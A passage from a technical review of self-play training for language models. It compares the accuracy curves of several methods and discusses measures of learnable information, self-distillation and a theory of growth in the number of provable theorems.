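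| Method | Highest accuracy | Round of the peak | Accuracy after round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 42.99% | 4 | 28.93% |
| STaR | 45.43% | 9 | 36.37% |
| SPIN | 47.55% | 7 | 37.41% |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | 48.27% | 9 | 41.58% |
| R-Zero | 48.74% | 9 | 44.32% |
| R-Diverse | 49.91% | 8 | 45.47% |

Every method improved, levelled off and then declined. The pattern was not confined to Qwen models or to mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 45.16% in round 5 and ended at 37.84%, and in a programming run, Qwen3-4B fell from 59.10% in round 6 to 51.70%.

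In the basic loop, single-attempt accuracy fell, and so did pass@8, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts. Pass@8 dropped from 75.4% at the peak to 55.6% after round 15. The average number of different correct methods the model found in eight attempts at a problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. Wang and colleagues report that this loop checked answers against ground truth. If so, wrong labels cannot explain the decline, but it is unclear how the loop obtained ground truth for questions that the model had invented.

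Other groups should repeat these runs. R-Zero peaked in the ninth round in these runs, but in the second or third when other researchers trained 4B models. Wang and colleagues also describe the run that peaked in round 4 as R-Zero in one passage and as the basic loop in others. They say they ran their main comparison themselves. Five of its averages for trained models can be checked against those Li and colleagues had already published, and all five agree to within 0.13 points. This is surprisingly close, since the stated variation between runs is up to 0.4 points.

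### Measuring what a new round adds

Wang and colleagues explain the decline by a shortage of anything new to learn. They call the new content in a round its "learnable information gain". To estimate it, they train a small language model, Pythia-160M, on the previous round's questions and answers, and measure how well it predicts the new ones. The cost of a text *x* is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{1}{q_i}$$

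where *n* is the number of tokens and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the small model gives to token *i* after reading the ones before it. The gain is the average cost of the new round minus the average cost of the previous one. If the small model's average cost is 1.8 on the old texts and 2.1 on the new ones, the gain is 0.3. If both cost 1.8, the gain is zero. When the small model fits the previous round perfectly, the gain is

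$$C_t = \mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1}) + H(p_t) - H(p_{t-1})$$

The first term measures how far the distribution of texts has moved between rounds, and the other two give the change in entropy.

In all six runs, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value between one and four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds of low gain gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% after round 15. Stopping when accuracy on held-out problems no longer improved did slightly better, at 47.0%, but the new measure needs no labelled problems. The measure is mainly useful for deciding when to stop. In the researchers' experiment, further improvement came from outside data, which added 2.1 points to the mathematics average.

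"Novelty" would be a more accurate name for this measure. If a proposer started writing random digits, the small model would predict them badly and the gain would rise, although the solver could learn nothing from them.

Liu and colleagues, whose position paper appeared six months earlier, define learnable information in a way that excludes noise. They consider all models *P* that stay within a given size and amount of computation, and look for the one that minimises

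$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the length of the model's description, and the second is the length of the code needed for the data that the model fails to predict. For the best model, the first term measures the data's epiplexity, which is the structure that a learner with those limits can use. The second measures what still looks random to that learner. Random digits have almost no epiplexity because no model can predict them. A list of even numbers also has little, because a very short rule describes it.

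To estimate epiplexity, the researchers train a model on the data and add up how much training lowers the cost of each token:

$$\sum_i\log\frac{P_M(Z_i)}{P_i(Z_i)}$$

*P<sub>i</sub>* is the model just before it first sees token *Z<sub>i</sub>*, and *P<sub>M</sub>* is the trained model. A token that takes 5 bits to encode at first and 2 bits after training contributes 3 bits. A random digit takes about 3.3 bits both times, so it contributes nothing unless the model memorises it.

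The researchers measured epiplexity in Absolute Zero tasks in two small experiments. In the first, stronger proposers wrote tasks with more epiplexity, and induction tasks had much more than deduction or abduction tasks. Measured epiplexity rose with solver size and then fell, which the researchers attribute to larger models memorising the data. In the second, they measured the tasks during continued self-play. Epiplexity fluctuated sharply instead of rising steadily, while the solver got worse and the proposer's tasks became less varied.

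These experiments are consistent with the claim in the paper's title, but they don't test whether increasing epiplexity would make the improvement last. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is new and not widely validated, and that the structure it detects may not help with a given task. They recommend updating the proposer and verifier as the solver improves, increasing the model's size and reasoning time, and having the model look for outside information. SPICE's use of documents is a simple version of the last idea.

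### Training on what the model already prefers

Wang and colleagues compare training past the point where gains stop to self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate itself. The researchers sampled the model's answers at temperature 0.7, which makes likely words more likely, and cut off the least likely words, so each round of imitation strengthens the model's existing preferences. Without these changes to the sampling, imitating its own answers would leave the model unchanged on average.

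Suppose the model can begin a solution in two equally good ways and chooses the second 20% of the time. At temperature 0.7, that share drops to 12%. If the model learns these new proportions and the process repeats, the share falls to about 6% and then to less than 2%, even though the second way works just as well as the first.

The proof covers imitation training, but the main runs used GRPO, in which attempts with a positive advantage work like examples to imitate and those with a negative advantage also change the model. The drop in the number of different correct methods is only partial support, because a less accurate model has fewer correct solutions to count. The 36.5% fall in entropy across solution methods after the peak is better support.

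### Can a closed loop create information?

Wang and colleagues also argue that a closed loop cannot add information about a skill. If *X* is the skill, *P<sub>t</sub>* is the model after round *t*, and neither the task generation nor the training uses any outside signal about *X*, then

$$I(P_{t+1};X)\le I(P_t;X)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Processing data cannot increase what the data reveal about something else.

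The inequality is correct, but it doesn't limit test scores, because mutual information doesn't measure the computation needed to use the information a model already has. The digits of a large number determine its prime factors, so anyone who knows the number has all the information needed to factor it, but factoring it may take more computation than they have available. A model that learns a faster method becomes more capable without receiving new information in this sense.

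Liu and colleagues make the same point with one-way permutations, functions that pair each input with exactly one output and are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An observer with unlimited time could always recover the input *X* from the output *Y*. An observer with limited time faces a gap in uncertainty of

$$H(X\mid Y)-H(Y\mid X)\ge c\log n$$

where *n* is the length of the input and *c* is a constant. Absolute Zero's abduction tasks work in a similar way, since Python runs a program forward and the solver must reason backward from the output. The task must not be too hard to reverse, however. If the solver can't find any pattern within its limits, the task is no more useful to it than noise.

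Computation also explains how R-Zero can improve at first without an outside checker. Suppose the solver is right on 60% of its attempts and rarely repeats the same mistake. The most common of ten answers is then almost always right, and training on it teaches the solver to reach in one attempt an answer that previously took ten. This benefit runs out as the solver's single answers come to match the most common one.

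Wang and colleagues accept that their argument does not cover ground-truth verification, because an outside checker adds information that the model lacks. For example, a solver might write one valid proof in a thousand attempts but be unable to tell which one is valid. The proof checker Lean can identify it, and training can then make similar proofs more common.

Even a perfect checker doesn't ensure that the proposer keeps writing useful tasks, as the padded theorems in Self-Guided Self-Play showed. The 15-round Absolute Zero run doesn't show how much an interpreter helps. The researchers report using the same verifier for every method they compared, so the run may not have kept Absolute Zero's usual Python checks.

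### When theory predicts continued growth

Chen and Li work out conditions under which self-play could expand the number of provable theorems indefinitely. In their June 2026 theory, theorems form a network, and two linked theorems are about equally hard for every prover of the kind being trained. They make five assumptions:

1. The system starts with a supply of theorems and their proofs.
2. Training on proved theorems produces a prover that succeeds at a rate of at least *p* on all but a small share *ε* of that kind of theorem.
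3. The prover's success rates on two linked theorems differ by at most *p*/2.
4. The proposer can list the neighbours of any theorem.
5. The network is infinite and well connected, and each theorem has a finite number of neighbours.

In each round, the proposer moves from a proved theorem to one of its neighbours. If the prover's success rate on the old theorem is at least *p*, its success rate on the new one is at least *p*/2. Repeated attempts should therefore find a proof, which a checker confirms and the next prover trains on.

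For a proposer that picks neighbours at random, "well connected" means that there is a constant *κ* such that every finite set *A* of theorems satisfies

$$\sum_{x\in A}\deg(x)\le\kappa\,|\partial A|$$

Here deg(*x*) is the number of links theorem *x* has, and |∂*A*| is the number of links that lead out of the set *A*. An endlessly branching tree with three links per theorem meets this condition with *κ* = 3. A single chain does not, because a run of consecutive theorems has only two links leading out, however long it is. The network is a chain if, for example, each new theorem only adds another digit to a multiplication.

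If *ε* is less than 1/(2*κ*²), the number of provable theorems after *t* rounds grows at least in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-1/(2\kappa^2)}\right)^{2t}$$

In the tree, *ε* must be below 1/18, or about 5.6%. With *ε* at 1%, the guaranteed number grows by about 10% per round. With *ε* at 10%, the theorem does not guarantee any growth.

The most important assumption in Chen and Li's theory is that success carries over to neighbouring theorems. They acknowledge that standard learning theory does not justify this. Their theory also assumes that one kind of prover can keep learning new theorems without growing, whereas Liu and colleagues argue that a model's size and reasoning time must increase.

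A prover that can prove more theorems does not necessarily produce more useful mathematics, since it could be learning to prove endless variations on arithmetic. When Bailey and colleagues' proposer was not shown the targets, it wrote theorems that did not help with them.

Growth may not be exponential if theorems form dense clusters with few links between them. Suppose each cluster has 100 theorems, all linked to one another, and each theorem has three links to other clusters. A proposer that picks a neighbour at random leaves its cluster only 3% of the time. Chen and Li suggest a proposer that favours neighbours leading to different parts of the network. In an idealised network of this kind, it would leave its cluster about 75% of the time. Prism's reward for neglected topics has a similar purpose.

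### Evidence from frontier developers

The self-play runs described so far used research models. None of the sources is a frontier developer's account of training a released model on tasks the model set itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and Reflection's Beam come closest, but AlphaProof's proposer does not learn, and only some of Beam's tasks came from automated pipelines. The largest solver among the six main systems was Self-play SWE-RL's 32-billion-parameter model.
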